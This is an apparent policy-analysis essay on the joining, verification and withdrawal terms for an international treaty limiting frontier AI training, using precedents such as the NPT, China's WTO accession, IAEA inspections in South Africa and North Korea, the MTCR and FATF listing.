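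The fixed date worked well for most of the world. The NPT has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues name only four states that have acquired nuclear weapons outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which left the treaty. But the treaty's only terms for a state that had acquired weapons after that date were to give them all up. The suppliers improvised terms for India some 34 years after its first test, and by then India could keep its weapons and get most of the benefits of membership. Pakistan soon asked for the same deal.

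### China's fifteen years of talks with the WTO

China's long wait to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, made its terms harder. China applied in July 1986 to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which dealt mainly with trade in goods. The WTO took over in 1995 with added rules on services and intellectual property, so China had to negotiate on those too. Each member could also demand concessions. China reached agreements with the United States in 1999 and the EU in 2000, and became a member on 11 December 2001.

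Its accession protocol, the document that sets out its terms, went beyond the duties of ordinary members.

| Subject | Ordinary WTO rule | Extra duty for China |
|---|---|---|
| Export taxes | Members may charge them | None, except on 84 listed products |
| Dumping (exporting below the normal price) | Importing states usually compare the export price with the exporter's home price | Importing states could use another country's prices instead, under a provision that expired after 15 years |
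| Surges of imports | A member may restrict a product from all sources if it proves serious injury | For 12 years, members could restrict Chinese goods alone, on weaker proof |
| Foreign investment | No general ban on demanding technology in return for approval | China may not make approval depend on handing over technology |
| Reviews | A periodic review of trade policy | A further review every year for eight years, and a final one by year ten |

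China did get some time to adjust, including three years to let all companies import and export freely and five to open its banking market. It accepted the extra obligations because secure access to foreign markets mattered more to it, and because reformers in Beijing wanted outside pressure for changes they already favoured.

The members could enforce the precise promises. The United States, the EU and others won cases against China's export restrictions on industrial raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014. China argued that its export taxes protected health and the environment. WTO judges ruled that the general exceptions, which can excuse breaches of the ordinary rules, did not apply to China's promise on export taxes because nothing in the protocol extended them to it. China dropped the rare-earth taxes in 2015.

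China said that once the dumping provision expired in December 2016, every member had to use Chinese prices. The United States and the EU disagreed. China brought a case against the EU, suspended it in 2019 and let it lapse a year later without a published ruling.

The wider dispute is about how China runs its economy. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented system. The Chinese government replied in a June white paper that China had kept its commitments. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because China could keep many of its specific promises and still disappoint the members. Cheap loans from state banks and quiet pressure on foreign companies to share technology are hard to prove, and much of the protocol on these matters is too general to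 settle a case. Once China had joined, the members had also lost most of their leverage, since the WTO has no procedure for expelling a member.

India could manage without what the suppliers withheld, though with some difficulty, and the most powerful supplier eventually wanted it as a partner. China needed access to the members' markets and had to satisfy each government that withheld its agreement. In an agreement on frontier AI, a state that makes its own chips would have a bargaining position more like India's, while one that imports them would be closer to China's. Either way, members would do better to define a joiner's special duties in terms of FLOP, numbers of chips and dates than to rely on promises about how it will run its industry.

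### The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues

The current draft by Scher and colleagues sets numbers of that kind. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Members must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run before it starts. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Members have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a monitored facility. The paper that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference keeps the ban, the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold and the cluster size.

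The draft's fifteen articles include no procedure for joining, so by default a new member would need the consent of every existing member. But under the draft, the Executive Council can amend the text by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Those two states could add an accession clause, and later change it, without anyone else's agreement.

The two council members would also control the training limits and the cluster size. The head of the coalition's technical body may change either at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either council member can veto it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power more widely, with a council of fifteen, ten of them elected, and a conference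 in which every member state had a vote.

A state that joins the current version late would accept limits that two other governments could tighten the following month. That makes the cost of complying (C) hard to estimate, and a state with a large AI industry would probably ask for a council seat before it signed. The draft allows the council to add members and to invite other states to take part in its debates without voting rights.

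The deadline for declaring clusters also needs to change. The 120 days run from the agreement's entry into force, so a state that joined in year three would have missed the deadline long before the agreement bound it. The NPT avoids this problem by requiring a late joiner to start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it accedes and to have that agreement in force within eighteen months.

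### Models, chips and plants that a joiner already has

Members could treat what a joiner has already built in four ways.

| Treatment | Models above the limit | Chips | Fabrication plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Run them but train them no further | Keep them but add none | Keep producing but don't expand |
| Grandfather | Run and retrain them under the old rules | Keep them outside the new rules | Produce without limits |
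| Phase down | Cut the chips or users they serve each year | Retire a share each year | Reduce output each year |
| Surrender | Delete them or hand them over | Destroy them or send them abroad | Dismantle them |

Requiring states that join later to surrender their models would achieve almost nothing, because a trained model is a file and nobody can prove that a state has kept no copy. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft lets owners keep running old models but limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

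A freeze is not enough if simply running a model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that the rules would then have to cover use as well as training. This matters more for states that join later than for founders, because a joining state's newest model may be stronger than any the members have. The members could allow the state to run that model only in monitored data centres and forbid its use for AI research.

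They also have to decide which models count as old. The draft's notes refer to models created before the agreement entered into force, but the draft has no rule for models that an outsider trains afterwards. If members accept every model a state has on the day it joins, they reward it for training a large one the week before. A cut-off date fixed before the text becomes public, like the NPT's, would remove that reward. But the agreement should offer a state that trained a model after the date some option between deleting it and being excluded, such as tighter conditions on running it. Otherwise the state will stay out, as India did with the NPT.

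Chips are easier to deal with, because inspectors can count them. Under the draft, owners keep their chips but must house them where inspectors can monitor their use. Surrendering them would be expensive, since a stock of 200,000 H100s would cost more than $6 billion to replace at 2025 prices. A freeze, under which a state may not replace its chips, would achieve much of the same result more slowly. If chips last five years, about a fifth of an evenly aged stock wears out each year. Grandfathering chips would be a serious mistake if it exempted them from monitoring, since a large fleet can be used to exceed the training limit within hours.

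Fabrication plants deserve the strictest terms. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws, because a plant can produce chips for many years. Their draft requires monitoring of chip production from fabrication onwards, and a halt to production wherever monitoring isn't possible. The council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year. A state that joins with its own plants would therefore face a freeze and possibly a phase-down.

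Few governments would dismantle such plants and depend on rivals for chips, though it isn't unthinkable. South Africa took apart six nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, but its government had already decided it no longer needed them and wanted to end the country's isolation.

### A state with 200,000 H100-equivalents joins in year three

Norland, an invented state, has 200,000 H100-equivalents, with 180,000 in a few very large data centres and the rest in smaller clusters. It trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP in year two and joins the agreement in year three. This example assumes that the members have corrected the deadlines to run from the day of accession, and that they let Norland keep its model. The staggered cluster dates in the right-hand column come from a schedule in the draft's appendix.

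| Duty | Identical terms | Two-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | None above 10²⁴ FLOP from day one | None above 10²⁵ for two years, then none above 10²⁴ |
| Runs above 10²² | Report and get approval from day one | The same |
| Further training of the 10²⁶ model | Up to 10²³ | Up to 10²⁴ for two years, then 10²³ |
| Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Declare and consolidate within 120 days | Declare and open to monitors on day one |
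| Clusters from 100 to 10,000 | Within 120 days | Within 100 days |
| Clusters from 16 to 100 | Within 120 days | Within two years |
| List of clusters and chips | Update every 90 days | The same |
| Moving chips | Give 14 days' notice and get approval | The same |

Nearly everyone gains from the staggered dates. Inspectors would reach 90% of Norland's chips on the first day, whereas they might wait four months under identical terms. Universities and small companies would get two years to move their machines. The risk is modest, because a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would have to run at half speed for about 117 days without interruption to perform 10²⁴ operations.

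The looser training limits help Norland's AI companies and hurt everyone else. Norland's whole fleet, at half speed, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. Over two years it could perform more than 10²⁸ operations, about 125 times what Norland's existing model took, without any run exceeding the limit. The founders' companies, which have been held to 10²⁴ FLOP for three years, would be competing with models trained on ten times as much compute, and every member would share the danger. If Norland refuses to join without some relief on training, the members could allow it one or two named runs with a fixed total of FLOP.

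Even that could tempt other states to wait. Suppose that, in the ten-year example, the transition cuts the yearly cost of complying from 10 to 7 for two years. A state that joined in year three would gain 5 in each of those years and 2 in each of the next five, for a total of 20. It would have gained the same 20 by joining at the start on the founders' terms, so it would lose nothing by waiting, and the delay would also leave it with a 10²⁶ model.

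The members can restore the advantage of joining early by ending the transition on the same date for everyone. If the lower cost applied until the end of year five, a founder would gain 35, while a state joining in year three would still gain 20. States that joined after year five would get no relief. Members could make an exception for poorer states, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with its grace period for developing countries, because relief based on a country's means gives it no reason to delay joining.

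An accession clause should also limit what an applicant builds while it negotiates. The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratification binds signatories but not an applicant that has signed nothing. The clause could require every applicant, from the day it applies, to observe the training limit and stop adding chips. If Norland had applied in year one under such a rule, it would have had to give up either its application or the 10²⁶ model.

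## Checking a new member's declarations and planning for its exit

Norland's terms all depend on its own count of its chips. If it has another 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building it never declared, inspectors will approve its training runs at one site while it breaks the limit at another. Or it might declare every chip, benefit from membership for a few years, and then leave with a larger AI industry than it had when it joined. Members can guard against a false declaration by checking it when a state joins, and against a quick departure through exit terms, which they have to write before anyone wants to leave.

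### South Africa's uranium

The closest precedent for an entry check is the IAEA's inspection of South Africa. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 with a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind that can fuel a bomb, and two enrichment plants that had never been open to international inspectors. It gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material on 30 October. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the inventory was complete, which is much harder than verifying that it is correct, because inspectors have to look for material the state hasn't shown them as well as weigh what it has.

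The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how inspectors compared South Africa's declared stock of enriched uranium with the amount its plants should have produced. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made its highly enriched uranium. The inspectors thought these insufficient and obtained more records, including import figures, accounts of past losses and the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Secretly producing more uranium would probably have used more electricity. The rules require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

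The team also calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The amount in the uranium fed into a plant should equal the total in the product and the leftovers. The figures didn't match at either plant. The pilot plant's managers had measured the leftovers loosely because they were worth little money, so the gap could have come from poor bookkeeping or from missing bomb material. The team saw every site it asked to see, including one in the Kalahari desert that the agency had identified itself. At that site, the team found a metal building on an air force range, took samples, and saw no evidence of nuclear testing. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

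Six months later South Africa's president revealed that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that neither the inventory nor the agency's 1992 report had mentioned a weapons programme. Yet South Africa had broken no rule. Kelley (2023), the weapons engineer on the agency's team, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the country had to declare its uranium but not what the uranium had been for. Similarly, even a perfect count of a state's AI chips would not show what models the state had trained on them, so the declaration has to cover past training runs too.

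By September 1993 the inspectors had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, according to IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They interviewed the programme's principal staff, read thousands of operating records, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant. The gap in that plant's balance shrank until the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent. In *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, the agency's head later said the careful wording reflected the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements".

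Reaching that conclusion on the highly enriched uranium took two years. Kelley reports that the agency finished verifying the initial inventory in 1995 and only in 2010 formally concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The process took this long even though the government wanted the inspectors to believe it and gave them almost everything they asked for. Checking a reluctant state's declarations would take longer and might not succeed.

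Even so, South Africa destroyed most of the weapons programme's documents in the week before the announcement, and the IAEA later lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections. Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. An AI agreement could require every applicant to preserve its purchase records, electricity bills and training logs from the day it applies.

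### An entry check for chips

To begin the check, the applicant would declare every cluster above the size limit, with its location, owner, chip types, serial numbers and power supply. It would also declare chips in storage, chips its companies rent abroad, its chip factories, and its past large training runs.

Members would then compare the list with sales and customs records. Most countries import their AI chips and cannot alter the manufacturers' records, which would give members an advantage that the IAEA lacked in South Africa. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are located. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts world production at 20.2 million chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. According to the paper, much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would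 leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also expect a census of existing chips to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because the few companies that hold most of the chips already have to keep records under export controls. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a census could prove that a government has no secret data centre, because the government may be able to make companies under its jurisdiction falsify their records.

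Smuggling makes the records much less reliable. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million. The gap between the low and high estimates of smuggled chips is therefore about 65% of that total. South Africa withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, and the IAEA accepted this. Members of an AI agreement couldn't let a new member do the same, because the suppliers' identities would be among their best evidence.

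If the applicant makes its own chips, inspectors have to reconstruct production from factory records, much as the IAEA did with uranium. Suppose a factory processed 10,000 silicon wafers with room for 60 processors each. If 40% of the processors worked, it made 240,000 usable ones, and if 50% worked, it made 300,000. A good-faith disagreement about the failure rate could therefore leave 60,000 processors unaccounted for. Checking deliveries of high-bandwidth memory would narrow the range if the memory came from abroad.

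Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres to count chips, check serial numbers and look for rooms missing from the plans. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also suggest inspections for undeclared clusters. These inspections would draw on satellite images, news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. The members need a right to visit places the applicant hasn't listed, because otherwise the visits will only confirm what it chose to show.

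Inspectors can use power data to choose where to make some of those visits. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, which is easy to spot in a utility's accounts. A hidden cluster of 5,000 needs only 7 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Inspectors should also look for declared sites that use less electricity than their declared chips would need, since some of those chips may be elsewhere.

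A state that generates its own electricity could keep a hidden site out of the utility's accounts, but the site's heat is harder to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly, and that infrared satellites may detect this. However, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and may struggle to tell either from other industrial buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal, but doesn't rule out concealment.

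Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Building a secret data centre takes electricians, network engineers and purchasing staff as well as AI researchers, and any of them might talk if the agreement offered rewards and protection to whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to interview them without officials in the room.

Finally, the members have to judge whether the declaration is complete, and because they will never have proof, they must decide how much doubt to accept. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered up to three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out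 underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

### How accurate the count has to be

If a state has imported 100,000 H100s and the records are uncertain by 5%, 5,000 chips may be missing. In training, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Together, the 5,000 chips could perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban starts, in about six days. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed for that format, they would need just over two days.

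| Missing chips | Share of 100,000 | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 6 days | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9½ months | 79 years |

To be sure that hidden chips could not be used to break the limit within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 80 of the 100,000, an error of less than 0.1%. No customs service keeps records that accurate. Someone with 5,000 hidden chips could break the ban within a week, but the last column shows that they would need over a year and a half to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, unless better algorithms reduced the compute required. An entry check with an error of 1% could therefore miss a small violation and still prevent a secret project at today's frontier.

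The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. In a state with 1,000 chips, a 5% error leaves 50 unexplained, and those would need a year and a half to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In a state with two million, the same error leaves 100,000 unexplained, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month. The members could set the permitted gap as a number of chips, say 1,000 per state, and focus most of their inspectors' time on the few states where a small percentage is still a large number of chips.

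If a new member declares fewer chips than the records show, that isn't proof of cheating. Chips fail, companies resell them, and some spend months in warehouses. If members treated every shortfall as a violation, they would accuse many honest states. Inspectors can use the records to work out how many chips to look for, then reduce that number through visits, power data and interviews. If each of these three methods missed a hidden cluster half the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. The failures wouldn't be entirely independent, because a government hiding a cluster will try to defeat all three methods at once.

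A full check could take years, but the members need not withhold all benefits until it ends. As in Norland's two-year transition, inspectors could start with the largest sites on the first day, and the members could release some benefits as each part of the check succeeds. North Korea's record in the NPT shows the risk of letting a state join long before anyone has checked its declarations.

### North Korea joins the NPT and leaves it

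According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010), North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which apparently would supply two nuclear reactors only if North Korea joined. More than six years passed before North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect and it submitted an inventory of its nuclear material.

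The inspectors found a problem within about two months. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium and the waste matched neither each other nor the fuel's declared history. North Korea might therefore have had undeclared plutonium, anywhere from grams to kilograms. Chips carry no comparable trace of how their owner has used them, so inspectors under an AI agreement would have to rely on logs that the owner could delete or forge.

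The IAEA asked to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Under Article X, a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The agency replied that the inspection duties continued during the notice period, but North Korea kept the inspectors out. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, according to a United Nations account.

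Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The freeze held for eight years, with IAEA inspectors present. But North Korea never let them finish checking its 1992 inventory, a task they estimated in 2000 would take three to four years, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later.

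On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect, as RFE/RL (2003) reported. Its government argued that only one day of its original withdrawal notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The other members have never settled whether North Korea left the treaty. The International Peace Institute recounts that the chair of the treaty's 2005 conference kept North Korea's nameplate to one side. If members accept the withdrawal, they must either do nothing or punish a state for using a right that the treaty grants. Doing nothing suggests that a state may prepare a weapons programme while it is a member and then leave. Some governments have discussed requiring states that leave to return any nuclear material they received from abroad. That would have had little effect on North Korea, which mined its own uranium and had designed its own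 reactor. A similar rule for chips would matter more in an AI agreement, because most countries couldn't replace the chips they import.

### Twelve months' notice or four

MIRI's draft treaty, in the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this problem by removing a state's ability to build or run dangerous AI before it leaves. A member may leave for the same reasons as under the NPT but must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help inspectors certify that it will no longer have this ability. It must hand over its chip clusters above the size limit and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. Members could still act against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

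Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving and surrender no equipment. He imagines an outside state that has been well behind, obtains enough chips to train at the agreement's limit, and starts to build the data centre. Members need to be free of the agreement before the data centre is finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period might keep members bound while the outsider overtook them.

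Finke also compares the four-month notice period with those in 86 international agreements studied by treaty-design researchers Koremenos and Nau. It falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require at least as much notice. The treaties below show the range.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason required? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
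| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after an initial 3 years | No | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | No | Japan |

None of these treaties makes a departing state hand over equipment, so MIRI's proposal goes well beyond them.

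The two proposals differ because they protect against different states. MIRI is worried about a member that leaves, and a year gives inspectors time to dismantle its data centres. Finke is worried that an outsider will catch up, and wants members to be able to respond. He would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. MIRI also expects a coalition strong enough to stop a state that breaks the rules, while Finke assumes that members cannot halt one another's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A member that the others cannot stop could ignore a demand for its chips, as North Korea ignored the inspectors.

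Finke's calculation depends on a limit close to today's frontier, which takes a very large data centre to reach. Under a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could reach the limit in six days with 5,000 chips in an existing building, so the time needed to build a giant data centre would not delay it. Four months' notice also gives the remaining members little protection if the departing state keeps its hardware. Norland could use its 200,000 H100-equivalents to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about two weeks after the notice expired.

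A fixed term may do more than the notice period to keep states in the agreement. Finke proposes that the whole agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A government that expects the limits to end soon has less reason to leave early. But he warns that AI developers confident of the end date could spend the remaining time preparing to expand.

### Why strict exit terms may keep states out

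A government that joins under MIRI's terms has to consider what would happen if it later needed to leave. It would probably leave because of an emergency, such as a rival's secret project, and would have to give up its chips just as that emergency arose. Suppose a state expects to gain 20 from ten years of membership, but to lose 150 if it leaves and has to give up its data centres. If it sees a 10% chance of having to leave, the expected loss is 15 and it still gains 5 by joining. At 15%, the expected loss is 22.5, so it stays out.

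Strict terms most deter states with large AI industries, which have far more to surrender than a state with a few hundred chips. These are also the states whose membership matters most. But strict terms may also make a government more willing to join, if it knows that its rivals can't leave with their data centres intact. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the government is more afraid of being trapped in the agreement or of being left in it alone.

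A compromise would let a departing state keep the chips it had when it joined and make it return those it acquired as a member. The state wouldn't lose anything it already owned by joining, and it couldn't use membership to build up a stockpile. The entry check would record how many chips it started with. This would work well for a state that joined with few chips, but Norland would still leave with 200,000 chips.

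MIRI's worry that a member could build up a chip industry and then leave also shapes its rules on trade between members. In the notes to the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI presumes that members will approve sales of chips to one another, but it does not presume the same for the machines that make them. If a state left with 100,000 new chips that wore out evenly over five years, it would have 40,000 after three years and none after five. If it left with a factory that made 100,000 a year, it would have about 300,000 working chips after five years and could keep replacing them for as long as it could maintain the machines and obtain materials. Members might therefore let a departing state keep some of its chips, but they should be much slower to let a new member build a factory.

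## Duties asked of states that stay outside

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. According to *Article 34*, a legal commentary, this rule follows from the sovereignty and independence of states but is not absolute.

The first article of MIRI's draft treaty, in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A government that hadn't signed would have no duty to give up its chips, because a treaty binds only its members. The members could, however, refuse to sell that government more chips.

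Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an outside state can take on an obligation without becoming a member if the members intend the obligation and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to create, because under Article 36 a state is presumed to agree to a right unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet its conditions, so members could offer outsiders a licence to buy chips on condition that they follow certain rules.

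Under Article 37, neither side can change or cancel an obligation accepted in this way without the other's consent, unless they agreed otherwise. This would be a problem for an AI agreement, because members may want to lower the FLOP limit as algorithms improve. An outsider that had accepted a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could keep that limit after the members had lowered theirs to 10²³. The written acceptance should therefore set out how either side can change or end the obligation.

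An outside state can be bound by a rule in two ways without accepting that particular rule. First, a treaty rule can become customary law, which binds states in general, but this usually takes years of consistent practice. Second, all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could do the same for AI chips if none of its five permanent members cast a veto.

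Members can also regulate their own conduct instead of imposing duties on the outside state. They may publish an opinion of its laws, decline to trade with it, or forbid their own citizens to help it. These measures place no new obligation on the outside state, but they may give it a reason to change.

### States that follow the missile rules without joining

Since 2014, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has had a formal status for adherents, which are states that commit to following its guidelines without becoming members. Seven rich democracies founded the MTCR in 1987 to coordinate their export controls on missiles, and it now has 35 members. Its guidelines focus on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members rarely license exports of these. According to its website, the MTCR isn't a treaty and places no legal obligations even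 on its members.

To become an adherent, a state writes to the French foreign ministry, which handles the group's correspondence. It promises to control everything on the members' list according to their guidelines, including any later changes. The members don't vote on whether to accept the promise. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes what adherents receive (SIPRI 2022).

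| | Members | Adherents |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting new members | Each has a veto | No say |
| Changing the control list | Decide by consensus | May propose changes, and must apply whatever the members adopt |
| Intelligence and refused licences | Share them through a protected database | No access |
| Meetings | Attend all of them | Attend occasional technical briefings, may meet the chair, and see some presentations if members agree |
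| Right to buy missile technology | None | None |

Only Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had taken up the Missile Technology Control Regime's offer of adherence by 2022, though the regime now lists Cyprus as well. SIPRI suggests that governments see adherence as "second class membership" and fear that it may never lead to full membership. Members have also offered the briefings irregularly, and many officials in outside states don't know about them.

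The four states that did adhere all faced opposition to their membership. Türkiye had blocked Cyprus's application for many years, and several members opposed Kazakhstan's. Russia has refused since 2004 to admit any more states from the EU or NATO, which rules out Estonia and Latvia. Adherence seems to appeal mainly to states that cannot become members, because no member can veto a declaration of adherence. In an AI agreement, it might suit Taiwan, whose chip factories the members need but whose accession China would probably block.

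### China's missile promises

China's dealings with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began long before the formal procedure. The United States imposed sanctions on China in 1991 and 1993 for missile transfers to Pakistan. It lifted them both times after little more than a year, when China agreed to follow the MTCR's terms without joining.

*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes a bargain between China and the United States. In November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. The pledge used the weight and range figures of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) but did not mention the group. A Chinese embassy spokesman pointed out that the MTCR had drawn up its rules without China. Less than an hour after the pledge, the State Department said it would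 waive sanctions for past transfers and again consider applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

The satellite deal lasted less than a year. In September 2001, the United States effectively blocked satellite exports to China for two years because a Chinese company had transferred missile technology to Pakistan despite the promise (Congressional Research Service, 2005). China applied for full membership in 2004. The United States and other members opposed the application, citing China's weak export controls, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed it as under review in 2026.

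China has partly kept its word, as its government has stopped transferring complete missile systems, according to a congressional report described by The Washington Times (2026). But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Chinese suppliers were still sending controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan in 2018, and that most of the cases Washington raised in 2022 went unresolved. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department concluded China had broken its 2000 commitment. The department's 2024 and 2025 reports don't mention Chinese missile transfers. The transfers may have declined, or the department may have stopped reporting on them.

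Several weaknesses in these promises would matter for AI. The MTCR has no way to check compliance, and its members are rarely punished for breaches, according to Clingendael (2017), a Dutch think tank. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, counted ten rounds of American sanctions on China by 2004. He found that sanctions on individual companies had little effect because most of the companies did no business with American partners. He also reported complaints that China read its commitments too narrowly. When it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, for instance, it insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan because it had announced them three weeks earlier.

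Washington granted its rewards on the day China made the promise. Members of an AI agreement could instead stagger the rewards, as they would during an entry check. They should require the declaration to cover private companies as well as the government, and set a date after which existing contracts no longer excuse a breach.

### Publishing a list of weak jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, but it and its regional partner bodies assess more than 200 countries and territories without waiting for outsiders to volunteer. Countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them go on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks all governments to take precautions against them, such as extra checks on transactions.

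Neither list creates a legal duty for the countries on it. Private banks apply much of the pressure by checking customers from listed countries more closely or dropping them.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund paper called *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political factors to control for.

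That is a surprisingly large effect, and the list may not have caused all of it. A government in trouble may both supervise its banks badly and frighten investors, and the controls may not fully capture this. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) studied 126 countries and found no general effect of listing on international bank flows. Listing does seem to change laws, though. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime.

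Listed countries have complained from the start that they had no vote. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF examined 47 jurisdictions and listed 23, none of which was a member. They included small islands such as Nauru and the Cook Islands. The International Monetary Fund found this process hard to reconcile with its own cooperative approach, and the FATF stopped adding names to that list. It now judges members by the same method as non-members, and has grey-listed several members, including Türkiye and South Africa. Most non-members are still represented only through the regional bodies. But Russia, Israel and Indonesia, which were all among the 23, later became members.

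An AI body could publish a similar list of states that allow large training runs without supervision. Investors, insurers and cloud companies might use it to decide where to fund, insure or build data centres. The threat of being listed would be strongest for countries that need foreign money to build them. The studies are much less informative about China, which can finance its own. Members would have to accept the same assessments, or outsiders would treat the list as a political weapon.

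### Certifying a state's AI rules

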